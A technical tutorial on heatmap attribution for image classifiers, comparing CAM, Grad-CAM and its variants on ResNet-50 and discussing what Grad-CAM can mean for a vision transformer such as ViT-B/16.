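# Gradient-based saliency for convolutional networks and attention-based attribution for vision transformers

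## How the two kinds of network hold an image, and what a heatmap is asked to show

An attribution method takes a trained neural network, one input and one of the network's outputs, and scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to that output. For an image classifier, the scores form an attribution map, which people usually draw as a heatmap over the image. A developer might use it to check whether the network classified an image as "boat" because of the boat or because of the water around it.

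Most of these methods were developed for one of two kinds of network. Convolutional networks led image recognition through the 2010s, and Grad-CAM, probably the best-known heatmap method, dates from that period and relies on their structure. Vision transformers followed in 2020. They contain attention weights, which look like a heatmap even before any method is applied, and a second group of methods developed around these weights. Researchers now often apply methods developed for one kind of network to the other. Whether that makes sense depends on how each network stores an image.

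### One image through ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It takes an image as a 224 × 224 grid with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window, the kernel, over the grid. At each stop, it multiplies the numbers under the window by learned weights and adds the results. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map. A layer has many kernels and so produces many feature maps, called channels. Each kernel uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image.

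The first layer has 64 kernels, each 7 pixels wide, and moves them two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the grid to 112 × 112. Later layers shrink it to 56, 28, 14 and then 7 positions on a side, while the number of channels grows to 2,048. Most layers sit in blocks with a residual connection, which adds the block's input x to its computed result F(x), so the block outputs F(x) + x. Kaiming He and colleagues added these connections because very deep networks were hard to train without them.

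The receptive field of one of the 49 final cells is the region of the image that can affect its value. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width. Start from 1, and for each layer add the kernel width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. In ResNet-50, the opening kernel adds 6 and the pooling layer after it adds 4. The sixteen later layers with kernels of width 3 add 24 on the 56-wide grid (three layers), 64 on the 28-wide grid (four), 192 on the 14-wide grid (six) and 192 on the last grid (three). The total is 483 pixels, which matches the entry for ResNet-50 in the article's code library, *receptive field*. That is more than twice the width of the image, so any part of the image can affect every final cell, even one in a corner.

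In practice the influence is far more concentrated. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how strongly each pixel affects a unit's value and found that the effect falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a Gaussian. The radius of this effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the theoretical field grows linearly with depth. Their proof covers simplified networks, such as ones with random weights. Still, this concentration is the main justification for the common practice of stretching a 7 × 7 map over the image and reading each cell as a summary of the 32 × 32 block of pixels beneath it.

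The readout, the step from the last grid to an answer, is short. ResNet-50 replaces each of its 2,048 feature maps by its mean over the 49 positions (global average pooling), and one linear layer turns the means into a score for each of 1,000 classes. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel k at row i and column j, the score of class c is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k} w^c_k \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

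where the weights $w^c_k$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training. This raw score is the logit. A last function, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and can pass for probabilities. Everything between the last grid and the logit is linear, and every position counts equally. Grad-CAM draws on both facts.

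### The same image through ViT-B/16

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as they could. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of their vision transformer, with patches 16 pixels wide. It cuts the 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a linear map turns into a vector, called a token, that also happens to have 768 entries. The network puts a class token in front of these, which starts as a learned vector and corresponds to no part of the image. It then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, because nothing else in the design encodes where a patch came from.

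Twelve identical layers follow, and the number of tokens never changes. In each layer the tokens first exchange information through attention, which twelve "heads" carry out in parallel. A head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, divides by √64, and applies a softmax over j. The results are 197 positive weights that sum to 1. Token i then receives the average of all the value vectors under those weights. Written for all tokens at once,

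$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{64}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

and A, with 197 rows and 197 columns, is the attention matrix. One image produces 144 of them, one per head per layer. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, passes them through a linear map, and sends each token separately through a small two-layer network, the MLP.

Both steps have a residual connection around them, so a token leaves the layer as its original value plus the output of each step. Both also begin with layer normalization. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an operation within each token that subtracts the mean of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each channel. The division makes every entry of the result depend on every entry of the token, which complicates any method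 that tries to split a score into separate parts.

After the twelfth layer, the network normalizes the class token once more and computes the logits from it (with a single linear layer, in the fine-tuned models). It does not use the final values of the 196 patch tokens, so a patch can affect the answer only if attention carried information from it to the class token, directly or through other patches. Using the class token is a design choice, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens, as ResNet-50 averages its cells. Averaging did very badly at first, but it worked about as well as the class token once they found that the learning rate was the problem and corrected it.

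A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring positions in every layer, whereas a token in a vision transformer can take in information from the opposite corner of the image in the very first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads do spread their weight over most of the image that early, while others focus on nearby patches. They also trained a ViT-B/16 without position embeddings, which reduces the image to an unordered bag of patches. In a test with five labelled images per class, its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, was about 61%, only slightly below the roughly 64% reached with position embeddings. Wall and colleagues point out that one can always drop the class token and arrange the other 196 tokens on a 14 × 14 grid for a visualization, but that doing so does not show that the transformer represents space internally.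 That caution seems right, but the network does learn some geometry from training, since its position embeddings are most similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column.

Swin, a later transformer, sits between these two designs because it mixes information by attention but ends like a convolutional network. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from patches only 4 pixels wide, which gives a 56 × 56 grid, and each token exchanges information only with the others in its 7 × 7 window. Every second layer shifts the windows by three positions so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, "patch merging" joins each 2 × 2 group of tokens into one, so the grid shrinks to 28, 14 and 7 on a side, the same sizes as in ResNet-50. Instead of using a class token, Swin averages the final 7 × 7 grid and applies a linear classifier, which Liu and colleagues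 found just as accurate. In the first stage an image has 64 separate windows, each with its own small attention matrices, and a single window covers the whole grid only in the last stage.

### The gradient of a logit

Many heatmap methods for these networks begin with a gradient. The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is a list of partial derivatives, one for each input number. Each derivative measures how fast the logit changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all 150,528 derivatives in one backward pass. Estimating them by changing one input at a time would take at least as many runs of the network as there are inputs, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. The backward pass can also stop early, at a feature map,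 a token or an attention matrix, and give the derivatives of the logit with respect to the values there.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made heatmaps this way in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that, close to a given image, the logit is almost a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights. Their map shows the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three colour channels. They used the logit rather than the softmax probability because of a problem they had met when generating images that a network scores highly for a class. One can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, without adding anything that belongs to that class.

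### Three questions for one heatmap

Describing a bright region of a heatmap as "what the network was looking at" conflates at least three ideas. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if that region changed. Contribution is how much of the score comes from that region. Localization is where the object is in the image.

Sensitivity and contribution come apart even in the simplest model there is. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

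$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, whatever the amounts, so an extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into $x_2$. Suppose someone has put $100,000 into $x_1$ and $1,000 into $x_2$. The total is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from $x_1$ and $10,000 from $x_2$ (the paper misprints the last figure as $1,000). It is correct to rank the second input higher by sensitivity, since its gradient is almost ten times as large, and the first higher by contribution, since it supplies most of the total.

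A contribution must also be measured from a baseline. The figures above compare the portfolio with having invested nothing. If we instead compare it with a person who put $95,000 into $x_1$ and nothing into $x_2$, the contributions to the difference become $5,250 and $10,000, which reverses the order again. Zero is a natural baseline for money, but it is much less obvious what "nothing" looks like in an image, because black, grey and blurred pixels are all inputs with their own effects.

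A sensitivity map of an image can be quite misleading when read as an explanation of the network's score. For a network that detects cars, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes the question sensitivity answers, "what makes this image more/less a car?", from the question of what makes the image a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a rooster half hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise the score, so a sensitivity map can highlight the flowers even though they are no evidence of a rooster. Sensitivity can also miss an input that the output depends on. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so sensitivity assigns x a score of zero, even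 though the output is 1 there and would be 0 if x were 0.

Reducing noise in the gradient does not help with this. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, averages the gradients computed on many slightly noisy copies of the input. In a regression with known true effects, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave each linear input a score of about one, regardless of its value. SmoothGrad's scores were steadier but still measured sensitivity.

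Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that for networks made of linear pieces, no map can in general capture both sensitivity and contribution. To capture both, a map would have to stay constant wherever the network behaves as one fixed linear function, and the map and the input together would have to determine the output. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, but a map has only D numbers, so it cannot generally meet both conditions. The paper's example is a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and to $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1. At (1.5, 1.5) and at (4, 4), the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Integrated gradients is a contribution method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline and multiplies by the distance covered. With a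 baseline of (0, 0), it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at the nearer point, but 10 and 6 at the farther one. The order changes because the path to the nearer point runs mostly through the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight.

Localization is a different question because its answer depends only on the image and is the same for any network. Simonyan and colleagues moved quickly from the gradient to localization, writing that the gradient marks the pixels that need the least change to affect the score, and that these pixels can be expected to lie on the object. They tested this by deriving boxes from their maps with the help of a colour-based segmentation step. The boxes had a 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. This is impressive for a network that never saw a box in training, but it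 is weak evidence about what the network used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a correct map of what it used will highlight the water and miss the boat, so a map that outlines the boat will be wrong about the classifier even though it localizes well. Agreement between a map and what the network used is therefore given a separate name, faithfulness.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) scored 13 attribution methods on eight networks, measuring faithfulness and localization separately, and found that rankings established on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. We therefore need to know what must be true of a network for a given heatmap to answer one of the three questions. A network may lack what a method needs, as ResNet-50 lacks attention matrices, or it may offer several candidates, in which case the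 map depends on which one the programmer picked. The awkward case is a method that runs without an error and returns a plausible heatmap even though the argument linking its numbers to the logit no longer holds.

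## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM in convolutional networks

ResNet-50 computes each class logit by averaging over the 49 cells of its last feature grid and applying one linear layer, so we can calculate exactly how much each cell contributed to the logit. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced a heatmap of these contributions, called a class activation map (CAM).

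### Swapping two sums

The logit is a sum over channels, and each term contains a sum over positions. Addition gives the same result in either order, so we can put the positions on the outside:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Each entry is the sum of the 2,048 activations at one position, each multiplied by its channel's weight for class c. An entry can be negative if the channels active at that position mostly count against the class. The average of the entries is the logit minus the bias $b_c$. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, which they say made little or no difference to classification, so in their networks the average equals the logit.

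CAM therefore measures contribution relative to a convenient baseline in which every activation in the final grid is zero, though probably no photograph produces such a grid. The map splits up the logit, not the probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a cell that adds 3 to "boxer" and 5 to "tiger cat" makes "boxer" less likely, even though it is bright in the "boxer" map. To explain why the network preferred one class to another, one would subtract one map from the other.

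Most image classifiers of the time ended in several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet with a convolutional layer, average pooling and a single linear layer, then train the networks further. This raised VGGnet's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. To get a box from a map, they kept the region above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around its largest connected part. On the ImageNet localization test, with five guesses allowed per image, this gave an error of 42.9%, against 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A hand-tuned rule for choosing the boxes lowered the error to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on object locations.

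### Grad-CAM's two formulas

Rebuilding a network has a cost beyond accuracy, because the resulting map explains the new network and not the one somebody wanted to understand. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by replacing the weights of the linear layer with gradients, which any differentiable network can supply. Their method runs the image through the network, backpropagates the logit as far as the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the feature maps under those weights:

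$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Z is the number of positions, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Software then usually rescales the map to the range 0 to 1 and enlarges it to cover the image.

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM gives CAM again. The gradient of the logit with respect to an activation in channel k is $w^c_k/49$ at all 49 grid positions, so averaging leaves it unchanged and $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/49$. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is therefore $M^c/49$, and its entries add up to $S_c - b_c$. Selvaraju and colleagues prove the equivalence in an appendix, up to a constant factor that disappears when the map is rescaled.

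The ReLU then removes the negative cells, so the remaining ones add up to more than the logit minus the bias, and the rescaling changes the sum again. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted to show only features that support the class, and they thought negative cells probably belonged to other classes. It clearly helps locate objects, since leaving it out raised their localization error from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the finished map gives a cell that lowers the score the same colour as a cell that had no effect, which hides part of what the network computed.

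Rescaling hides the strength of the evidence, because the brightest cell gets the value 1 however little it contributed. The Grad-CAM paper describes an experiment in which a picture of a dog and a cat was altered slightly, so that the network VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still picked out the two animals, which the paper interprets as a sign that the method is robust. The localization is robust, but someone who saw only the "boxer" map could not tell that the network had all but ruled out a boxer.

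Grad-CAM's original localization results are now mainly of historical interest. On VGG-16, its boxes had a top-1 error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt version of the network. CAM had the lower top-5 error, at 45.14% against 46.41%. A box only counts if the class is also right, and the original VGG-16 misclassified 30.38% of the images, while the rebuilt one misclassified 33.40%. That difference is larger than either gap in localization error, so the results show that Grad-CAM localizes about as well as CAM without any retraining, but not that it draws better maps.

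Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images and recording how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods, but the correlation was weak.

A more persuasive case for Grad-CAM is that it helped researchers find a bias in a network they had trained on image-search pictures to tell doctors from nurses. The network's accuracy fell to 82% on a more balanced test set, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. A map can be useful in this way without being exact, as long as someone checks the suspicion it raises.

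### What averaging the gradient loses

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for networks without the pooling step, and for those networks the proof no longer applies. Suppose a network flattens its last grid into one long list and applies a single linear layer. Every position in every channel now has its own weight. The smallest useful case has one channel, a 2 × 2 grid and no bias:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = 4\cdot(-1) + 2\cdot 3 = 2$$

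The top-left cell lowered the score by 4 and the bottom-right cell raised it by 6. Multiplying the two grids cell by cell shows this directly. Grad-CAM instead averages the four weights first, which gives 0.5, and multiplies the whole feature map by that number:

$$A \odot W = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0.5\,A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM's map peaks at the cell that lowered the score. Setting that cell's activation to zero would raise the logit from 2 to 6. The ReLU can't correct the map because it only removes negative values, and none remain after averaging the gradients.

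The entries of the Grad-CAM map also add up to 3, while the logit is 2. In general, the sum of gradient times activation over a channel equals Z times the product of their two means, plus Z times their covariance across positions. Grad-CAM keeps the first term and loses the second. Under average pooling the gradient is constant, so the covariance is zero and nothing goes missing. In the example the weight is lowest where the activation is highest. The covariance is −0.25, and four times that is the missing −1. (A covariance of zero would only guarantee the right total. The individual cells could still be wrong.)

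Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed skipping the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

HiResCAM's guarantee holds when the map comes from the last convolutional layer and only one linear layer follows. The gradient then equals the weight, each product is one of the terms the network sums to get the logit, and the map sums to $S_c - b_c$. Average pooling followed by a linear layer meets the second condition, since the two together form one linear step. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end this way in their standard form, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture for them.

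*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) extended the proof to a network that scores a scan slice by slice and then averages the scores, which is another linear step. The proof does not extend to VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. The gradient there describes only the linear piece that the network is on for the current input, so, like sensitivity, it can be zero for an activation that mattered. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture, and for sensitive uses they recommend designing the network so that the proof applies.

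To see how much Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ in practice, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects from 20 classes. They then measured the distance from each method's map to the true contributions of the cells. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, but its map equals the true contributions by definition on these networks, so the result is not evidence for the method. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

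Grad-CAM's maps overlapped more with the outlines of the objects than HiResCAM's did, with 31.8% overlap against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of maps, with five people judging each pair. They found Grad-CAM's maps more focused on the object for most classes, and usually bigger and smoother too. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map bigger 14% of the time.

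The map that was wrong about the network matched the object better and looked better to people. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object should never be used to measure whether an explanation is correct, and I think their result makes that hard to dispute. In their chest scans, HiResCAM placed the evidence for two lung abnormalities in the lungs, while Grad-CAM, on the same network and scans, highlighted the body wall and the heart. A radiologist relying on the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a sound network or, in the opposite case, trusted a bad one.

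### Other ways to weight the channels

Several later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change the weights. Grad-CAM++, from Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, started from a complaint about images with several objects of one class. Imagine three feature maps of 80 cells that respond to different parts or instances of the object, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. If the gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and whatever triggered the third map almost vanishes from the picture. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average by a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

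$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad \alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

Chattopadhyay and colleagues set $Y^c = \exp(S_c)$, where $S_c$ is the logit. Using the logit itself as the score would make the ratio 0/0, because a network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear and its second and third derivatives are zero. With the exponential, the ratio simplifies to $1/(2 + g\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab})$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit at a cell, so computing it needs only first derivatives.

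The Grad-CAM++ paper tested both methods on ImageNet by dimming each image according to its heatmap and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. The average drop was 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. This test somewhat favours larger maps, since they leave more of the image visible.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, identified three problems with the derivation of the Grad-CAM++ coefficients. It has only one equation per class for thousands of unknown coefficients, so infinitely many solutions exist. It treats the coefficients as constants while differentiating, although they depend on the activations. Finally, $\exp(\lambda S_c)$ would be as good a choice as $\exp(S_c)$ for any positive λ, but would give different coefficients.

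Lerma and Lucas also found that most of the Grad-CAM++ coefficients for a typical image on VGG-16 lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and that the coefficients clustered around one half across 10,000 images. When the coefficients are nearly equal, they have little effect, and Grad-CAM++ is close to ordinary Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. In their tests, Grad-CAM++ beat this simpler method by only 1% to 6%, but beat standard Grad-CAM by about a quarter. A few coefficients reached extremes near −1.4 million and 560,000 because nothing keeps the denominator away from zero (a weakness that comes up again with global attention).

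Dropping the negative gradients also makes Grad-CAM++ ignore every channel in ResNet-50 with a negative weight for the class, because the gradient in channel $k$ is $w^c_k/49$ everywhere. Grad-CAM++ therefore loses the exact split of the logit that Grad-CAM gives on this architecture, which I would call a step backwards for explaining the score.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Score-CAM* that one channel can have a higher gradient weight than another even though its region, shown to the network alone, raises the score less. Their method therefore doesn't use gradients. It stretches each feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it. The network scores each masked image, and a softmax over all the channels turns these scores into channel weights. This requires one run of the network per channel, or 2,048 runs for the last grid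 of ResNet-50.

In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues multiply each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but set negative gradients to zero first. They wanted maps with finer grids from earlier layers, which they could combine with the coarse map from the last layer to locate objects more precisely.

The 2 × 2 example separates these methods into two groups. Its top-left cell contributed −4 to the logit and its bottom-right cell 6.

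| Method | What multiplies each activation | Top-left cell | Bottom-right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | the channel's average gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | a weighted sum of the channel's positive gradients | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score-CAM | the channel's score on a masked image, after softmax | 4 | 2 |
| LayerCAM | the cell's own gradient, if positive | 0 | 6 |
| HiResCAM | the cell's own gradient | −4 | 6 |

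(Values are before the final ReLU, and those for Grad-CAM++ use the gradient of the logit.) Any method that gives a channel a single positive weight, however it calculates that weight, must put the peak in the top-left cell, where the activation is highest. With many channels, the errors can partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

### From a grid cell to the pixels beneath it

Even a perfect account of the last grid covers only 49 cells, while the person reading the heatmap wants to know about pixels. Zhou and colleagues expected each unit to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field, so they simply enlarged the map to the size of the image. For ResNet-50, that means a factor of 32 in each direction. The enlargement is usually done by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into smooth contours that can seem to trace an object, even though all of the detail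 comes from 49 numbers.

A coarse grid alone can make localization noticeably worse. Zhou and colleagues measured a localization error of 49.34% for the original GoogLeNet, which has a 7 × 7 grid, and 43.00% for their version with a 14 × 14 grid, although the original classified images more accurately. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that even a 14 × 14 grid was too coarse to capture the thin frames of bicycles.

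A deeper problem is that the proof behind CAM divides the logit among the cells but doesn't show which pixels gave each cell its value. In ResNet-50, each cell's receptive field covers the whole image, so any pixel could have contributed. Reading the map as showing which pixels matter therefore relies on the finding by Luo and colleagues that influence is concentrated near the center of the receptive field.

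Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct attribution is known. They took a version of VGG-16 with a final 14 × 14 grid and permanently set to zero all weights connecting the grid's bottom nine rows to the next layer. The receptive fields of the other five rows do not reach the lowest 54 rows of pixels, so these pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% when no weights were zeroed.

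They then made 200 test images with one animal in the upper part and another of the same species in the dead zone. Half were collages of two photographs and half came from an image generator. They scored each heatmap by dividing the square root of the summed squared values in the dead zone by the same quantity for the whole map. An evenly bright map would score 49%, and a map that had no brightness in the dead zone would score 0%. On the collages, Grad-CAM scored 22.7%, Grad-CAM++ 28.8% and Score-CAM 19.9%, and the figures for the generated images were similar. Grad-CAM had this fault despite passing an earlier check, in which researchers randomize a network's weights to see whether the map changes.

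This happens for the same reason as in the 2 × 2 example. The gradient is zero in the bottom nine rows, but Grad-CAM averages it with the gradient from the top five and weights the entire feature map by that average. If a channel responds to fur, and fur in the upper part raised the score, Grad-CAM also highlights the fur at the bottom.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a small untrained network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the half that the network ignores. I find this less informative than the experiment. With random weights, the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU keeps only the positive cases, so we should expect a positive average.

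HiResCAM scored exactly 0% in the experiment, as its formula requires, but it erred in the other direction. Its map was blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image could not influence the score. The band that accounts for the difference, more than a third of the image, can influence the score through the receptive fields of cells higher up, and HiResCAM assigns that influence to the locations of those cells. This attribution was correct for the grid, and the error came entirely from treating a cell as the pixels beneath it. How much the band affected the score is unknown, but the effect may have been rather small if Luo and colleagues are right about the concentration of influence.

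Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested Grad-CAM on networks closer to ordinary ones. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of a VGG11 or a ResNet-18, and gave each its own classifier at the end. The top-left and bottom-right photographs showed the same class. For the top-left classifier, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only the top-left photograph could have affected the logit. LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradient, avoided the error. The ResNet-18 result matters because that network normally ends in average pooling, where Grad-CAM is exact. Here each classifier pooled over only a quarter of the grid, so the gradient was not the same everywhere and Grad-CAM was no longer exact.

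The same study offers some support for treating each cell of the last grid as representing the pixels beneath it. Rao and colleagues computed integrated gradients at the pixels, where the maps are very noisy, and blurred them with a wide Gaussian window. On VGG11, the blurred maps located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same images. The rank correlation between their localization scores was 0.80, up from 0.34 without the blur. This agreement would be surprising if the cells had little to do with the pixels beneath them.

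Computing the maps at an earlier layer gives a finer grid, such as 56 × 56 in ResNet-50, and each cell has a smaller receptive field. But many nonlinear layers then lie between the map and the logit, the gradient varies across positions, and neither the equivalence of CAM and Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM's guarantee holds. Rao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM localized very poorly at early layers. At the last layer, multiplying the gradient by the activation worked about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage over pixel-level methods seems to come from being applied at the last layer.

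## What "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can mean

Grad-CAM needs a stack of feature maps and the gradient of a logit with respect to them. In ResNet-50, both come from the last grid before pooling, and the result is an exact split of the logit. ViT-B/16 has no such grid. Each of its twelve blocks computes several arrays that could be reshaped into feature maps, and the original method gives no rule for choosing one. Wall and colleagues listed the options and concluded that "Grad-CAM on a ViT" does not identify a specific formula.

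### Six places in one block

A block normalizes its tokens, applies attention and adds the result to them, then normalizes again, runs the MLP and adds once more. (The running total that collects these additions is called the residual stream.) Wall and colleagues list six places where one could stop and take "feature maps":

| Place in the block | Size | Gradient at the patches in the last block |
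|---|---|---|
| Normalized tokens before attention | 197 × 768 | not zero |
| Attention matrix of one head | 197 × 197 | not zero in the class token's row |
| Output of one head | 197 × 64 | zero |
| Normalized tokens before the MLP | 197 × 768 | zero |
| Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 | zero |
| Tokens leaving the block | 197 × 768 | zero |

The last column applies to networks like ViT-B/16 that read the class from the class token.

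For tables with one row per token, the usual method drops the class token and treats each of the 768 columns as a channel with 196 values, one per patch. The analogy is reasonable because the normalization and the MLP apply the same weights to every token, much as a convolution kernel does at every position. For attention matrices, the heads are usually treated as the channels, and the class token's row in each head provides the 196 values.

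The table includes the MLP's input and output but not its hidden layer, which may be the best candidate. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) generated images that strongly activate single units of a ViT-B/16. The images were uninterpretable for queries, keys and values, but showed recognizable patterns for the 3,072 hidden units inside the MLP. One of these units seemed to respond to gravel. On a photograph of a lizard on a stony road, it was active at the stony patches and not at the lizard, just as a feature map in a convolutional network is active where its feature appears.

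The next choice is the gradient. Let $F_{ik}$ be entry k of token i, with i = 0 for the class token. The weight of channel k can be either of these:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_{ik}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_{0k}}$$

The first averages the gradient over the patches, as Grad-CAM does over grid cells. The second uses the gradient at the class token. In both cases the score of patch $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k F_{ik})$.

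If a table has a separate copy for each head, one can sum the copies before or after the ReLU. If one head gives a patch 3 and another gives it −2, the patch scores 1 when the sum comes first and 3 when the ReLU comes first. Finally, the program lays out the 196 scores row by row as a 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

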